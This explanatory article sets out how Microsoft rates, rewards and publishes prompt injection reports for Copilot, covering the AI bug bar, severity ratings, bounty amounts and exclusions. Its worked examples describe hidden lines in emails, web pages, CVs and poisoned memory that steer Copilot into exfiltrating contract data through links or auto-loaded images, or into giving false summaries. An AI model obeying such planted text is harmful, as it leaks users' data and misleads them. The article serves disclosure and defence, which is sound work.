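# How Microsoft rates, rewards and publishes reports of prompt injection in its AI products

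## What happens to a prompt injection report sent to Microsoft

Copilot is Microsoft's name for a family of AI assistants that run on large language models. People use consumer Copilot through a personal Microsoft account, in a browser, on a phone or inside a messaging app. They use Microsoft 365 Copilot at work, where it can read an organisation's email, files and chats. Security researchers outside the company test both, and their findings often involve prompt injection, which means getting a language model to follow instructions that its operator or user did not intend it to follow. The researchers send their findings to the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), which rates and answers reports of vulnerabilities in Microsoft's products.

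### What Copilot reads and does

Microsoft's training unit *Explore how Microsoft 365 Copilot works* describes how Copilot answers a request. The user types the request in an app such as Word. Copilot searches the emails, chats, documents, calendar events and meetings that this user can open, adds relevant text from them to the request, and sends it all to the model. Microsoft calls this step grounding. The answer then goes through further checks and returns to the app.

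Copilot does all this with the user's own access rights. Microsoft's security documentation for Copilot describes this as a limit on the damage, since an attacker who injects a prompt can reach only what that user can reach. This does limit the damage, but a finance director or a company lawyer still has access to a great deal.

Copilot can also take actions for the user. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork overview* (2026) describes a version that sends emails, posts in Teams, schedules meetings and reorganises files, with the user approving each action beforehand. Users can also set up tasks that start when an email arrives. A stranger's email can therefore start the task that reads it, which makes the user's approval an important check on what the task does next. According to Spataro's *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (2026), on 17 November 2026 Microsoft made a new Copilot start page, which combines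 ordinary chat with Cowork, generally available and began rolling out another product, Autopilot, to customers in its early-access programme.

### How an email becomes an instruction

A language model receives its input as one continuous run of text, which includes the user's request, the operator's standing rules (the system prompt) and whatever Copilot has fetched. Ho reported in *Safeguarding AI against ‘jailbreaks’ and other prompt attacks* in December 2024 that prompt attacks exploit models' inability to tell the user's instructions apart from the material they are supposed to work on. Developers also train modern models to follow instructions in plain language, which makes the models useful but also means that a sentence in that material can steer them.

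A user who tells an email-summarising assistant to forget its rules and write something obscene is attempting direct prompt injection, also called a jailbreak. In indirect prompt injection, which Microsoft also calls cross-prompt injection, someone else attacks the user through content the assistant reads. For example, a stranger could send the user an email with a line in white type on a white background, telling the assistant to find a confidential contract and pass it on. The user sees an ordinary message and asks for a summary, and the assistant may obey the hidden line.

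In *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, Microsoft (2025) explains that the hidden line can come from an email, a web page, a shared document or data that another software tool returns to the model, and that a plain text file is enough.

The harm Microsoft sees most widely reported is exfiltration, which means moving data from where it is allowed to be to a place the attacker controls. Some attacks require the victim to click a link, but others need no action, as when Copilot's answer contains an image that the browser fetches from the attacker's server. An injection can also make the assistant take actions the user didn't want, such as sending colleagues a phishing link from the user's own account.

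Copilot reads documents so that they will influence its answers, so influence alone can't be the test for a vulnerability. Microsoft therefore treats prompt injection as a technique, and calls it a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as a data leak or an unintended action. Many injections cause neither. This distinction is workable for MSRC, but it is less satisfactory when a planted sentence makes a summary false and the reader acts on it. The reader may lose money even though no data has leaked and Copilot has done nothing on its own.

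### From the portal to closure

MSRC asks researchers to follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The researcher reports the flaw to Microsoft privately, Microsoft gets a chance to fix it before attackers learn of it, and the researcher gets public credit. Microsoft's *How MSRC coordinates vulnerability research and disclosure while building community* (2025) describes MSRC as the coordinator, working with the product teams and the researchers.

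Researchers submit reports through MSRC's Researcher Portal. Microsoft's *Report an issue and submission guidelines* asks for the product, any special configuration, steps to reproduce the attack, a proof of concept and an explanation of what an attacker could gain. For consumer Copilot, Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* also asks for the conversation ID, which identifies the chat in which the attack worked. The ID probably matters more here than it would for ordinary software, because a model's output is partly random and an injection that worked for the finder may fail when Microsoft tries it.

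*What to expect when reporting vulnerabilities to Microsoft* (Microsoft, 2023) explains how Microsoft handles a report. A triage team first checks whether the report describes a security vulnerability, which typically takes up to two US business days. The portal shows the report as "New" during this check. If the report doesn't describe a vulnerability, Microsoft closes it with the status "Complete - NA". Otherwise, Microsoft assigns it a case number and a case manager, who answers the finder's questions from then on.

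The report then moves to "Review/Repro", which lasts from a few days to two weeks. MSRC tries to reproduce the attack and assesses its severity. The case manager may ask for more detail, and Microsoft requests a reply within three US business days. If the report needs the same fix as another open case, the portal labels it "Duplicate", but Microsoft still publicly thanks the finder once it has fixed the problem.

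MSRC sends cases it has rated Important or Critical to the engineers of the product concerned. It closes cases it has rated Moderate or Low, cases it has decided not to fix, and cases it considers "by design", meaning that the reported behaviour is intended or expected and so is not a vulnerability. The case manager informs the finder, and the portal then reads "Complete", as it does for a case that ended in a repair. Microsoft warns that "Complete" does not mean anyone has fixed anything in these closed cases, so a finder's screenshot of the status is weak evidence of a fix. In October 2026, Microsoft (2026) also introduced "Complete" and "Not Complete" as assessments of reports across its bounty programmes.

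Preparing the fix ("Develop" in the portal) usually takes longest, and Microsoft doesn't say how long. Microsoft does not count on stopping every injection, so it tries to design its systems so that a successful one does no harm. When the researcher Johann Rehberger reported a leak through images, Microsoft blocked that route and then similar ones, including certain untrusted links. MSRC can therefore truthfully call a case fixed while the model remains vulnerable to the same kind of planted text.

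In the last stage before closing a case, Microsoft releases the fix. For software that customers install, it often does this in the monthly security update on the second Tuesday. Copilot runs largely on Microsoft's servers, where Microsoft can fix it without any action by customers. The case manager then confirms the fix, MSRC credits the finder on its acknowledgements page, and the finder is free to publish. Microsoft gives this permission in its account of fixed cases, but neither the 2023 description nor the submission guidelines contains a matching rule for finders whose reports MSRC closed without a fix.

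### Four decisions, four possible answers

Microsoft decides whether the finding is a vulnerability, how severe it is, whether to pay the reporter and whether to assign a CVE number. A favorable decision on one of these does not guarantee the next.

Microsoft bases the wording of its definition of a vulnerability on the rules of the international CVE programme. Its *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* requires a weakness in the logic of software or hardware that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability when someone exploits it. A successful attack can fall outside this definition. For example, researchers often get an assistant to recite its hidden system prompt, but Microsoft states in the AI bug bar, its published severity table for AI systems, that this is not a vulnerability.

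MSRC severity is Microsoft's rating of a flaw as Critical, Important, Moderate or Low. Microsoft's *Security Update Severity Rating System* bases this rating on the worst theoretical outcome of an attack, regardless of how likely anyone is to carry one out. A CVSS score is a number from 0 to 10, calculated with an industry formula from properties of the flaw, such as whether an attack works over a network or needs the victim to do something. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams maintains the formula, according to Microsoft's *MSRC Glossary*. Both scales call their top level "critical", so a news story about a "critical" Copilot flaw may be referring to either one.

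A bounty is a payment for finding a vulnerability that meets the published terms of a reward programme. Microsoft paid more than $60 million in bounties between 2013 and March 2025. After MSRC has assessed a case, a separate bounty team reviews it, and severity is only one of the factors it considers. Microsoft limits the Copilot programme to tests with a personal account, and normally pays nothing for an injection that affects only the person who carries it out. A serious flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot can therefore fall outside this programme, although Microsoft may still pay for it under other terms. A finder who gets no money may still get public acknowledgement if the report leads to a fix.

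Since February 2025 the Copilot programme has accepted findings of Moderate severity, but under the 2023 description MSRC closes Moderate cases without sending them to the engineers. Taken literally, the two documents also allow Microsoft to pay for a flaw that it does not then repair. The description is older than the Copilot programme, which opened in October 2023, so practice may well have changed since.

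A CVE is a public identifier for one vulnerability. For example, CVE-2025-32711 identifies EchoLeak, a flaw that let an attacker use an email to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. The number helps customers, security companies and journalists confirm they are discussing the same flaw. Only a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can issue one. Microsoft is the CNA for its own products, so it decides whether a flaw in them gets a number.

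Customers need CVE numbers for installed software so they know what to update, but they usually have nothing to do when Microsoft fixes a flaw in a hosted service. In March 2025 Microsoft wrote that, for the sake of transparency, it now discloses all critical cloud CVEs, including those that require no action. That commitment covers only critical flaws, so a researcher may make Copilot leak data, see Microsoft fix the leak and receive a bounty, but still get no CVE.

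### The 2019 guidance

Microsoft was classifying attacks on machine learning well before Copilot existed. In November 2019, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues wrote triage guidance for an internal working group on engineering practices for AI. The guidance supplemented the table Microsoft already used to rate ordinary software flaws, and covered only deliberate attacks that would cause a security incident or require a fix.

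Prompt injection is not among the guidance's nine entries, which include corrupting a model's training data, copying a model by querying it, recovering the private data behind a model, and fooling a self-driving car with coloured light on a stop sign. The nearest entry is "neural net reprogramming", in which an attacker uses a crafted query to make a system do a task its creator did not intend. The guidance's example is a face recognition service with weak access controls, which outsiders build into apps that harm people, such as a deepfake generator.

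In that example the attackers send the queries themselves. In an indirect injection, an innocent user sends the query, and the attacker has written something that the system reads while handling it. The attack is worthwhile only if the system reads text from strangers and also has access to something private or can act for its user. Most of the spam filters, image classifiers and face recognition services that Marshall and colleagues had in mind did not do both, but Microsoft 365 Copilot is designed to. The 2019 guidance now directs readers to MSRC's newer classification for AI systems, the AI bug bar, where prompt injection is the first entry.

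## The AI bug bar and how severity is set

Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) introduced the AI bug bar on 8 August 2023, two months before the Copilot bounty opened. Andrew Paverd, a research manager at Microsoft, explained in *Hunting for AI Bug Bounty* (2024), an episode of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, that the bug bar came first because a company has to define what counts as a bug before it can pay for one, and Microsoft's older definitions did not cover systems like Copilot.

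The AI bug bar adds to those older definitions. If someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from a badly configured storage account, MSRC still rates that as ordinary information disclosure. Making a model respond slowly counts as denial of service, as it would for any other server.

### The 2023 version

The first AI bug bar had three categories. Inference manipulation covered attacks that change a model's response to a single request without changing the model itself. Model manipulation covered tampering with the training data, code or settings during training. The finder had to show an effect that persisted in the finished model, such as a working hidden trigger. Inferential information disclosure covered attempts to infer information about the training data, the model or other people's inputs by querying the model.

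Microsoft classed prompt injection under inference manipulation and called it "command injection", to make clear that getting text into a prompt is not in itself a vulnerability. Under the 2023 definition, the injected text had to change the model's behaviour substantially, for example by making it perform a completely different task. Injecting irrelevant information did not count. The term was also broader than prompt injection because it included commands hidden in pictures.

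This definition is hard to apply when an email makes Copilot's summary false, because Copilot is still doing the task it was given. Microsoft would have had to decide whether that was a substantial change, and the launch post doesn't specify what counted as substantial.

The category's other entry was input perturbation, in which an attacker slightly alters a valid input to make the model produce a wrong output, for example by doctoring an image so that a classifier mislabels it. To qualify, the alteration had to produce errors consistently and have a demonstrable security impact.

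Microsoft also excluded effects that reach only the attacker. If people trick their own assistant into writing something absurd and nobody else sees it, MSRC does not consider that an in-scope vulnerability. Microsoft suggested reporting such cases through the product's ordinary feedback channel. It gave higher severity to manipulated responses that other users saw directly or that fed into decisions affecting them.

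The exclusion depends on who is affected, regardless of who types the prompt. If a person types a crafted question into their own chat and gets back part of a stranger's conversation, the finding stays in scope because it affects the stranger. A finder therefore usually needs two accounts, one for the attacker and one for the victim. Microsoft encourages this in the Copilot bounty rules, which allow researchers to set up test accounts to prove that data crosses between them but forbid them to touch anyone else's data.

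### Prompt injection in the current table

Microsoft's current bug bar uses the term prompt injection and defines it as the ability to inject instructions that make the model generate unintended output "resulting in a specific security impact". The security impact requirement is new, and how far the model deviates from its task no longer matters.

MSRC rates an injection Critical if it lets an attacker exfiltrate another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, with no interaction by the user. If the attack needs interaction, such as one or more clicks, the rating is Important. Microsoft gives no severity rating to an injection that only lets the attacker influence the output, and classes it as a content-related issue. The same ratings apply to input perturbation.

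A prompt injection is therefore Critical, Important or unrated. The type of data doesn't affect the rating either, since trivial and confidential information both count as "another user's data".

The AI bug bar's distinction between attacks with and without user interaction follows a similar one in Microsoft's severity table for online services. That table applies it to cross-site scripting, an older kind of attack in which a web page runs an attacker's code in the victim's browser. The Critical example is a flaw that exposes login sessions without any action by the victim. The Important example also exposes login sessions, but doesn't specify that the victim takes no action. The table also has a Low example, in which victims must enter the malicious code themselves. The AI bug bar has no such lower step, so an attack that needs one click and an attack that needs the user to paste in a stranger's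 prompt both appear to be Important. The bounty rules partly address this by excluding attacks that require "extensive or unlikely user actions", but that exclusion affects payment and doesn't settle the severity rating.

MSRC treats the AI bug bar as a guideline and also considers how easy the flaw is to exploit. Since February 2025, it has used the online services table alongside the AI bug bar for consumer Copilot, according to Microsoft's *Exciting updates to the Copilot AI bounty program* (2025). The AI bug bar alone has no Moderate rating for prompt injection, but either the ease of exploitation or the online services table could produce one. Microsoft does not explain which table applies when the two give different ratings.

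In July 2024, Paverd said that MSRC reproduces the attack, then works out its severity with the product's engineers, who start on a fix at the same time. In Microsoft's 2023 account, the engineers receive a case only after MSRC has rated it Important or Critical. Paverd's account is probably the better guide to how MSRC handles Copilot reports, because it is more recent and specifically about AI.

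### Working out secrets from a model's answers

The rating for inferential information disclosure depends instead on how sensitive the data is. Microsoft took the data classes from the online services table it had published in April 2023 (Microsoft, 2023).

Exposure of Highly Confidential data would do significant harm to the business, its shareholders, partners or customers. Microsoft's examples include customer data, payment data and software tokens, which can give access to an account. Exposure of Confidential data, such as confidential source code and business account data, would do moderate harm. General data is business data not meant for the public, such as a postal code that isn't linked to a person. Public data includes open source code and announced financial results. Microsoft lists real-time location data under General. That seems low for data that could reveal where a particular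 person is, though MSRC could presumably count it as customer data.

The table below gives the ratings for each kind of disclosure.

| What the attacker works out | Highly Confidential or Confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| A sensitive attribute of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| A training record itself | Important | Moderate | Low |
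| A sensitive property of the whole training set | Moderate | Low | Low |
| The model's architecture or weights | Critical | Important | Low |
| Another user's inputs | Important | Low | Low |

Training-data reconstruction means producing a sufficiently accurate copy of a record that the attacker could not have obtained without the model. For example, someone might get a model to output a customer's address from a document used in training. In attribute inference, the attacker already has part of the record and uses the model to work out the rest. In model theft, the attacker builds a functionally equivalent copy of the model from its answers alone.

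For all these findings, the category applies only if the attacker can be sufficiently confident that what the model reveals is accurate. Language models readily make up convincing addresses and account numbers, so a finder who gets a model to print something that looks like a customer record still has to show that the record is real. Microsoft does not publish a threshold for sufficient confidence.

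Model theft has the only Critical rating in the table. Reconstructing a customer's data from a confidential model's training data is rated Important at most, and that rating covers "one or more records" without rising with their number. Microsoft may rate theft higher because the whole model is lost, while reconstruction may recover only a record or two, but that would not explain why recovering many records is rated no higher.

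Extraction of other users' inputs raises a similar problem, because the same loss to the victim can be rated differently depending on how the attacker gets the data. Suppose another user's chat contains payment details. The rating is Important if an attacker gets them by questioning the model, but Critical if the attacker uses a planted email that needs no click. Missing access controls that expose another customer's sensitive data are also Critical under the online services table.

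In 2023 Microsoft said it separated the categories because ordinary disclosure reveals data directly, while inferential disclosure only lets someone infer something about it. That explains the lower ratings for a statistical guess about whose data was in a training set. The reason is less convincing for input extraction, because Microsoft's example is a model that reveals part of another user's input to the attacker.

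### Content issues

Microsoft assesses content-related issues separately, under its Responsible AI principles, and does not rate them on the scale from Low to Critical. These issues include inaccurate or offensive answers and prompt injections that only change an answer.

Researchers can still report these issues through MSRC's portal. In the rules of its Microsoft 365 Copilot bounty from early 2026, Microsoft asks them to select "AI derived harm" as the security impact. MSRC also has a separate acknowledgements page for AI safety. So Microsoft may publicly thank a researcher for reporting a content issue, but the bug bar doesn't show how serious Microsoft considers it.

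There is a reasonable case for keeping the two apart. Language models often make mistakes without any attacker, and if MSRC treated every wrong summary as a vulnerability, it would have little time for reports of data theft. The harm from a wrong answer also depends heavily on what the reader does next. Security engineers, who can determine whether data left the company, are poorly placed to judge how misleading a paragraph is.

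Microsoft classifies injected falsehoods as content issues, which groups deliberate deception with accidental errors. This is a problem because an attacker can choose who sees the falsehood, when they see it and how it is worded.

Other AI vendors draw a similar line. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025), a study of 264 vendors, found that those with rules for AI most often exclude jailbreaks and hallucinations (things a model makes up), while model extraction is among the flaws they most consistently accept. The study also compared policies with recorded incidents and found that vendors and researchers both concentrate on technical vulnerabilities, although most incidents observed in practice involve content safety. A table like Microsoft's therefore leaves out most of the observed incidents. This does not prove that a severity scale for content would help,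 since many of those incidents may have had no attacker.

### What Microsoft changed, and when

Microsoft reserves the right to change the AI bug bar at any time, and the page has no revision log, so most dates have to come from other documents.

The name changed from "command injection" to "prompt injection" between August 2023 and July 2025. Paverd was still using both names in July 2024. By July 2025, Microsoft was citing the bug bar for the rule that an injection becomes a vulnerability when it has a security impact.

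In 2023 Microsoft gave a manipulated response higher severity if other users saw it. Under the new rule, such a response has no severity unless it has a further effect. This is arguably the most important revision for Copilot, because it excludes the kind of injection that is easiest to produce.

In April 2025, CyberMaterial's *Microsoft Expands AI Bug Bounty Program* (2025) still listed model manipulation as one of the three AI categories. Microsoft later dropped it from the bug bar, probably by February 2026, when the award table for its Microsoft 365 Copilot bounty included only the other two.

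Before that, Microsoft had rated model poisoning Critical when the model's output reached or affected other users, and Low when the output affected only the attacker. The removal may have had little effect on outside researchers, since few of them have access to Microsoft's training data. MSRC can still rate a poisoning attack, because Microsoft keeps the right to classify flaws the table does not cover.

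Microsoft dropped system prompt extraction more gradually. The 2023 launch post listed it as a vulnerability type and included the system prompt among the data whose class would determine severity. A later version of the table kept the entry but marked it "Not in scope" for every class of data. In the latest known version, online in June 2026, Microsoft says it does not consider system prompt extraction a vulnerability.

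This makes sense if the prompt contains only standing rules, because the finder sees text about the assistant and nobody else's data. It makes less sense if a developer has put a password or a customer's details into the prompt. Arguably, the developer's mistake is then the vulnerability, and MSRC can rate the exposed password under its ordinary categories. An attacker may also use the rules to write a better injection, but MSRC can rate that injection by what it achieves.

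Microsoft also revised the online services table between April and late November 2026, adding a definition of a cross-tenant flaw. A tenant is an organisation's own separate area within a Microsoft service. A flaw now counts as cross-tenant only if it is on the server and lets an attacker in one tenant reach any other tenant, not just one fixed in advance. The table lists several cross-tenant flaws as examples of Critical severity, so the definition could matter when MSRC uses the table for a Copilot report. The AI bug bar itself refers only to "another user", who may work for the same company as the attacker.

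### One email under the bug bar

An attacker might use a hidden line in an email to instruct Copilot to find the price in the reader's latest draft contract and send it to a web server the attacker controls.

A researcher would probably start by sending the email to their own account and asking Copilot about it. Copilot follows the injected instructions and prints the price from the researcher's own contract. The injection works, but it affects only the researcher. MSRC would not rate it, because the 2023 exclusion covers this case and the current table requires an effect on another user.

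Now the email goes instead to a purchasing manager, who asks Copilot for a summary. Copilot follows only part of the hidden line. It leaves out the visible message and writes about the contract, but sends nothing to the attacker's server. The manager already had access to the contract, so nobody learns anything they shouldn't. This is a content-related issue and has no severity rating. In 2023 it might well have counted as a vulnerability, because Copilot performed a different task and showed the result to another user.

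The outcome would be the same if the attacker had wanted a false summary from the start. The attacker could use the line to make Copilot report that the supplier has new bank details, and the manager could pay the wrong account. That loss might exceed what the contract price was worth.

In the next case, Copilot obeys fully and ends its summary with a link whose address contains the price. If the manager clicks the link, the browser sends the address, including the price, to the attacker's server. The attacker gets another user's data after one click, so the rating is Important.

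Finally, Copilot's answer contains an image instead of the link. The browser fetches the image automatically, which sends the price in the same way. The manager has done nothing except ask for a summary, so the rating is Critical.

This last rating depends on whether the manager's question to Copilot counts as user interaction, which the bug bar does not define. A zero-click attack usually means one in which the victim takes no action aimed at the attacker's content, so asking an assistant to go through the morning's mail would not count as interaction. Asking it to summarise the attacker's email in particular comes closer to counting.

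The model has the same weakness in all these cases, but the rating ranges from nothing to Critical. Much of the difference comes from the software around the model. If Microsoft stops Copilot's answers from loading outside images, the Critical case disappears. If it also blocks the link, the Important case disappears too, leaving the manager with only a strange summary. Microsoft prefers such defences, which it calls deterministic, because they guarantee that a particular attack will fail, whereas training a filter to recognise hidden instructions only makes an attack less likely to succeed.

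This is a sensible way for a security team to measure severity, since it directs engineers to the places where data gets out. It also means that readers can't learn much from a rating about how easily an outsider can control the model.

### Attacks that work only sometimes

The severity ratings do not include a success rate. An injection that works every time falls under the same entry as one that works once in twenty attempts, although MSRC may consider the difference as part of ease of exploitation. Microsoft has not published how much weight it gives this. Its general severity system, from which the AI bug bar derives, uses the worst theoretical outcome, however unlikely, which conflicts with considering ease of exploitation.

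There is a good argument for giving reliability little weight in attacks by email. Suppose an injection works one time in ten, and an attacker sends it to a hundred employees who each ask Copilot about it once. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9<sup>100</sup>, or more than 99.99%. With a success rate of one in a hundred, it is still about 63%. Sending email costs little, and the attacker may need only one contract. Reliability matters more if failures are visible, because the first employee who sees a strange answer may warn the others.

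Reliability matters more to the finder. Under Microsoft's *Example Report Submissions to the MSRC*, a report without a reliable proof of concept could be rated only low quality, and the proof had to work "within a reasonable period of time". Since 20 October 2026, a report has needed a reliable, minimised proof of concept to count as Complete. Completeness can affect the award. Microsoft judges it on the finder's first submission and assesses severity separately.

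MSRC may rate an injection Critical and still mark the report Not Complete because the attack works only occasionally. This fits the aim of rewarding good reports, since engineers need to reproduce an attack before they can test a fix. But some of the unreliability comes from Copilot, and a better report can't remove it. Microsoft also asks for the root cause "to the extent possible", and outsiders can rarely establish why a model followed one instruction and not another.

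### Injections that stay in memory

Some assistants store facts and preferences between conversations. An attacker who plants an instruction in that memory can influence answers long after the original email is gone. Microsoft calls this AI memory poisoning and says the assistant then treats the planted instruction as the user's own preference.

The AI bug bar has no entry for persistence. MSRC would have to rate the eventual effect, so a stored instruction that later leaks data without a click should be Critical, just as if it had leaked the data at once. Persistence hardly affects the rating at that level, because there is no higher rating for an attack that leaks something every day for a month.

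It matters more when only the assistant's answers are affected. Suppose a planted memory makes an assistant recommend one supplier whenever the purchasing manager asks for advice. Each answer is a content issue, and apparently two hundred of them would still be only a content issue. The manager has no suspicious email to look back at and may have no reason to connect the answers. Writing to a user's saved memory is arguably a privileged action on that user's behalf, which would make it at least Important. The bug bar doesn't define "privileged", so a finder could make this argument and MSRC could reject it without either contradicting the text.

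### Assistants that take actions

The word "privileged" is harder to apply when an assistant can act. Microsoft's examples include an assistant sending phishing links from the user's account and running an attacker's commands with the user's rights. Both actions would presumably be privileged, but it is harder to say whether moving a meeting or renaming a file would be.

The online services table has a finer scale for such cases. In cross-site request forgery, a hostile website makes the victim's browser send a command. Microsoft rates an unwanted password reset by an administrator Critical, a change of email address that leads to the loss of an account Important, and a personal note added to an account Moderate. Under the AI bug bar, Microsoft would have to class adding the note as either a privileged action or not a vulnerability.

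User approval also complicates the severity rating. Microsoft relies on the user's explicit consent where it can't otherwise prevent an injection from doing harm, and Copilot Cowork asks before it sends an email. If an injected instruction prepares the email and the user clicks "approve", the attack required user interaction, which suggests a rating of Important. Microsoft could also argue that there was no vulnerability because the user authorised the action. The answer should depend largely on whether the approval screen showed the full message and its recipient, since a user who sees only "Send the reply?" has not been told what they are approving.

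Severity is clearer for tasks that start automatically. If an arriving email starts a task that sends data out without asking anyone, there is no user interaction under any definition, so the severity in the table is Critical.

The hardest case is an agent that makes judgements, such as one a company uses to rank job applications. An applicant could hide a line in a CV telling the agent to put that CV first. No data would leave, and the agent would only be ranking applications, as it was meant to. Under the current table, this looks like influence on the output, which has no severity rating. The 2023 version covered this case better, because Microsoft then gave higher severity to manipulated responses that fed into decisions affecting other users, and the other applicants would fit that description fairly well.

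## What the Copilot bounty pays for

Microsoft opened what is now the Copilot bounty on 12 October 2023 to pay for reports of flaws in the AI features of its search engine, Bing. According to the revision log on the programme's page, Microsoft changed the scope to Microsoft Copilot in April 2024, and to a list of Copilot versions plus Bing's AI-generated search results in October 2024.

On 19 November 2024 Microsoft raised the awards to between $4,000 and $30,000. The award table then had only three rows, one for each category in the AI bug bar of the time, and the awards were the same for all three. A high-quality report of a prompt injection (classed as inference manipulation) earned $30,000 if the severity was Critical and $12,000 if it was Important.

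Microsoft has since cut these amounts sharply, to $8,000 and $4,000 for the same two reports by May 2026. The cut is hard to date because the log has no entry for it. The most likely dates are 21 January 2025, when Microsoft added ordinary web flaws to the table, and 16 May 2025, when it "updated" the table without giving details. Microsoft kept the $30,000 maximum, but for other kinds of flaw. Windows Central's *Microsoft pays security researchers $20M following AI-backed surge in bug reports* correctly gave that maximum for Copilot in August 2026, but someone who had found a prompt injection could easily think it applied to their report.

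On 6 February 2025 Microsoft added the versions of Copilot inside WhatsApp and Telegram to the bounty programme, started paying for Moderate findings and gave the programme its present name. Microsoft advertised up to $5,000 for a Moderate flaw, but the maximum award for a Moderate prompt injection in May 2026 was $1,000.

The later entries record smaller changes. In March 2025 Microsoft told researchers to use personal accounts and dropped Bing's AI search from the bounty because its address now led to Copilot. On 16 September 2025 it removed model manipulation from the award table to match the AI bug bar, so it had probably already removed the category from the bug bar. In October 2025 it added Copilot Mode, a feature of the Edge browser, to the bounty. The largest change since then came on 20 October 2026, when Microsoft stopped grading reports as high, medium or low quality.

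### Type, severity and report quality

Microsoft sets each award according to the type of vulnerability, its severity and the quality of the report. These are the amounts Microsoft offered in May 2026 for high-quality reports of the types most relevant to prompt injection.

| Type of vulnerability | Critical | Important | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | $30,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
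| Server-side request forgery | $20,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| Improper access control | $20,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| Information disclosure | $12,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| Inference manipulation | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Inferential information disclosure | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |

In code injection, the attacker runs their own code on the target system. In server-side request forgery, the attacker makes Microsoft's server send a request to an address the attacker chooses. Findings rated Low in severity earn nothing. Microsoft reserves the right to pay more than the amounts in the table.

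The type of vulnerability can affect the reward more than its severity. An Important code injection earned $20,000, two and a half times as much as a Critical inference manipulation. Even a Moderate code injection earned more than an Important inference manipulation.

Microsoft still applies its old grading to reports submitted before 8am Pacific time on 20 October 2026. Under that grading, a report needed a reliable proof of concept to rate above low quality, and also a correct explanation of the attack to rate as high quality. A report of a Critical inference manipulation was worth $2,000 if it was low quality, $5,000 if medium and $8,000 if high.

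Microsoft now rates reports as either Complete or Not Complete. In its *M365 Bounty Program*, which covers the online versions of office products such as Outlook and Teams, a Not Complete report earns a tenth of the full award. If Microsoft applies the same ratio to Copilot and has kept the amounts from May, the Critical injection would still earn $8,000 with a Complete report, but only $800 otherwise. The best report would then earn ten times as much as the worst, up from four times.

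Someone whose report would have been medium may gain from this, if Microsoft accepts it as Complete. Finders whose attack works only occasionally are worse off. If they report it at once, they may get only a fraction of the award. Microsoft may add money if a working exploit follows within 90 days, but doesn't promise to. If they wait until the attack is more reliable, they may lose the whole award to someone else, because Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, the terms for all its bounties, give it to the first eligible submission.

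### One attack under three labels

Suppose a web page contains a hidden instruction, and a user asks Copilot in the Edge browser about that page. Copilot follows the instruction, and a private detail from the user's chats goes to the attacker's server without the user clicking anything. MSRC rates the flaw Critical, and the finder has written a high-quality report.

If Microsoft files this as inference manipulation, because the page manipulated the model's response, it pays $8,000. If Microsoft files it as information disclosure, because private data got out, it pays $12,000. If the hidden instruction also makes Copilot run the attacker's code on Microsoft's server, the finding also fits code injection, which has a $30,000 award. Microsoft pays only the highest award for which a submission qualifies, so the finder gets $30,000 rather than the three awards' total of $50,000.

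This rule helps the finder if Microsoft accepts that several labels apply. Every injection that exfiltrates another user's data also discloses information in the ordinary sense, so a Critical one would presumably earn the $12,000 for information disclosure. The $8,000 award for inferential information disclosure would then rarely apply to data theft, though Microsoft may well intend it to. Microsoft has not published how it chooses between the two types.

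An injection that makes Copilot act on the user's behalf is harder still to classify. The finder could call it improper access control, worth $20,000, because the attacker had no right to perform the action. Microsoft could answer that Copilot was authorized to act because it used the victim's access, and that the only flaw was the manipulation of the model. Both descriptions are accurate, but the award differs by $12,000 depending on which one Microsoft chooses.

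Under the November 2026 version of the guidelines, a finder who disagrees with MSRC's decision has 30 days to ask in writing for one re-review. The re-review can cover severity, eligibility and the amount of the award. MSRC's second decision is final.

Splitting the chain into separate reports is unlikely to earn more. The injection has no severity rating without a way to get data out, and the method of getting data out may earn nothing by itself. For instance, Microsoft normally excludes a redirect to another web address unless the finder combines it with something else to produce a more severe flaw. Repeating one attack in several places can pay better. Microsoft treats a flaw that appears in several products as a set of variants if each needs its own fix, and makes up to ten awards for them. If one repair on the server fixes the flaw in Copilot both in the browser and in WhatsApp, Microsoft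 would presumably pay once.

### Findings that earn nothing

Microsoft has widened its exclusion for prompt injections that affect only the attacker. In November 2024 it excluded injections whose output only the attacker saw or whose decisions affected only the attacker. The newer rule requires a security impact on another user, so it also excludes an injection that shows another user a false summary.

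Microsoft also tightened the exclusion for system prompts. The 2024 rule covered hallucinations, in which the model "supposedly" leaked its hidden instructions but had made them up. A finder who leaked the real text could still hope to be paid. By May 2026 Microsoft was excluding every attack aimed at leaking any part of the system prompt, whether or not the text is real. This fits the current bug bar and saves MSRC from comparing each submission with the real prompt.

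A language model asked to run a command may print a convincing result without running anything, because its training data contained many such results. Microsoft doesn't pay for these hallucinations, but real code injection earns the highest rewards in the programme, so finders have a strong financial reason to tell the two apart. A screenshot of the chat is poor evidence. To show that the code ran, a finder needs an effect outside the conversation or a result the model could not have guessed.

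The bounty also excludes flaws in OpenAI's models, which Microsoft asks researchers to report to OpenAI. This exclusion probably applies when the finding concerns the model alone, and not when Copilot gives the model private data and a way to send it out. A broader reading could exclude much of the programme, since a model's failure to separate instructions from data makes prompt injection possible. Microsoft can't mean it that broadly, because it still offers money for inference manipulation.

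Microsoft also excludes public vulnerabilities that someone has already reported to it or that the wider security community knows about. Everyone in that community knows that prompt injection exists, so the rule must refer to particular flaws. It is less clear whether the rule would exclude a finder who takes a published trick for getting data out of a rival's chatbot and is the first to show that it works on Copilot.

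The finder must also keep the flaw confidential until Microsoft has fixed it, and Microsoft asks researchers to hold back detailed exploit code for another 30 days. Security researchers often set a deadline for the fix to stop a vendor from delaying indefinitely, but anyone who imposes one on Microsoft forfeits the bounty.

### Patterns under investigation

The exclusion that could rule out the most reports is for "vulnerability patterns or categories for which Microsoft is actively investigating broad mitigations". This is reasonable enough, because if Microsoft knows that one design fault causes fifty separate bugs and is already replacing the design, it would learn very little from paying for a report of each bug.

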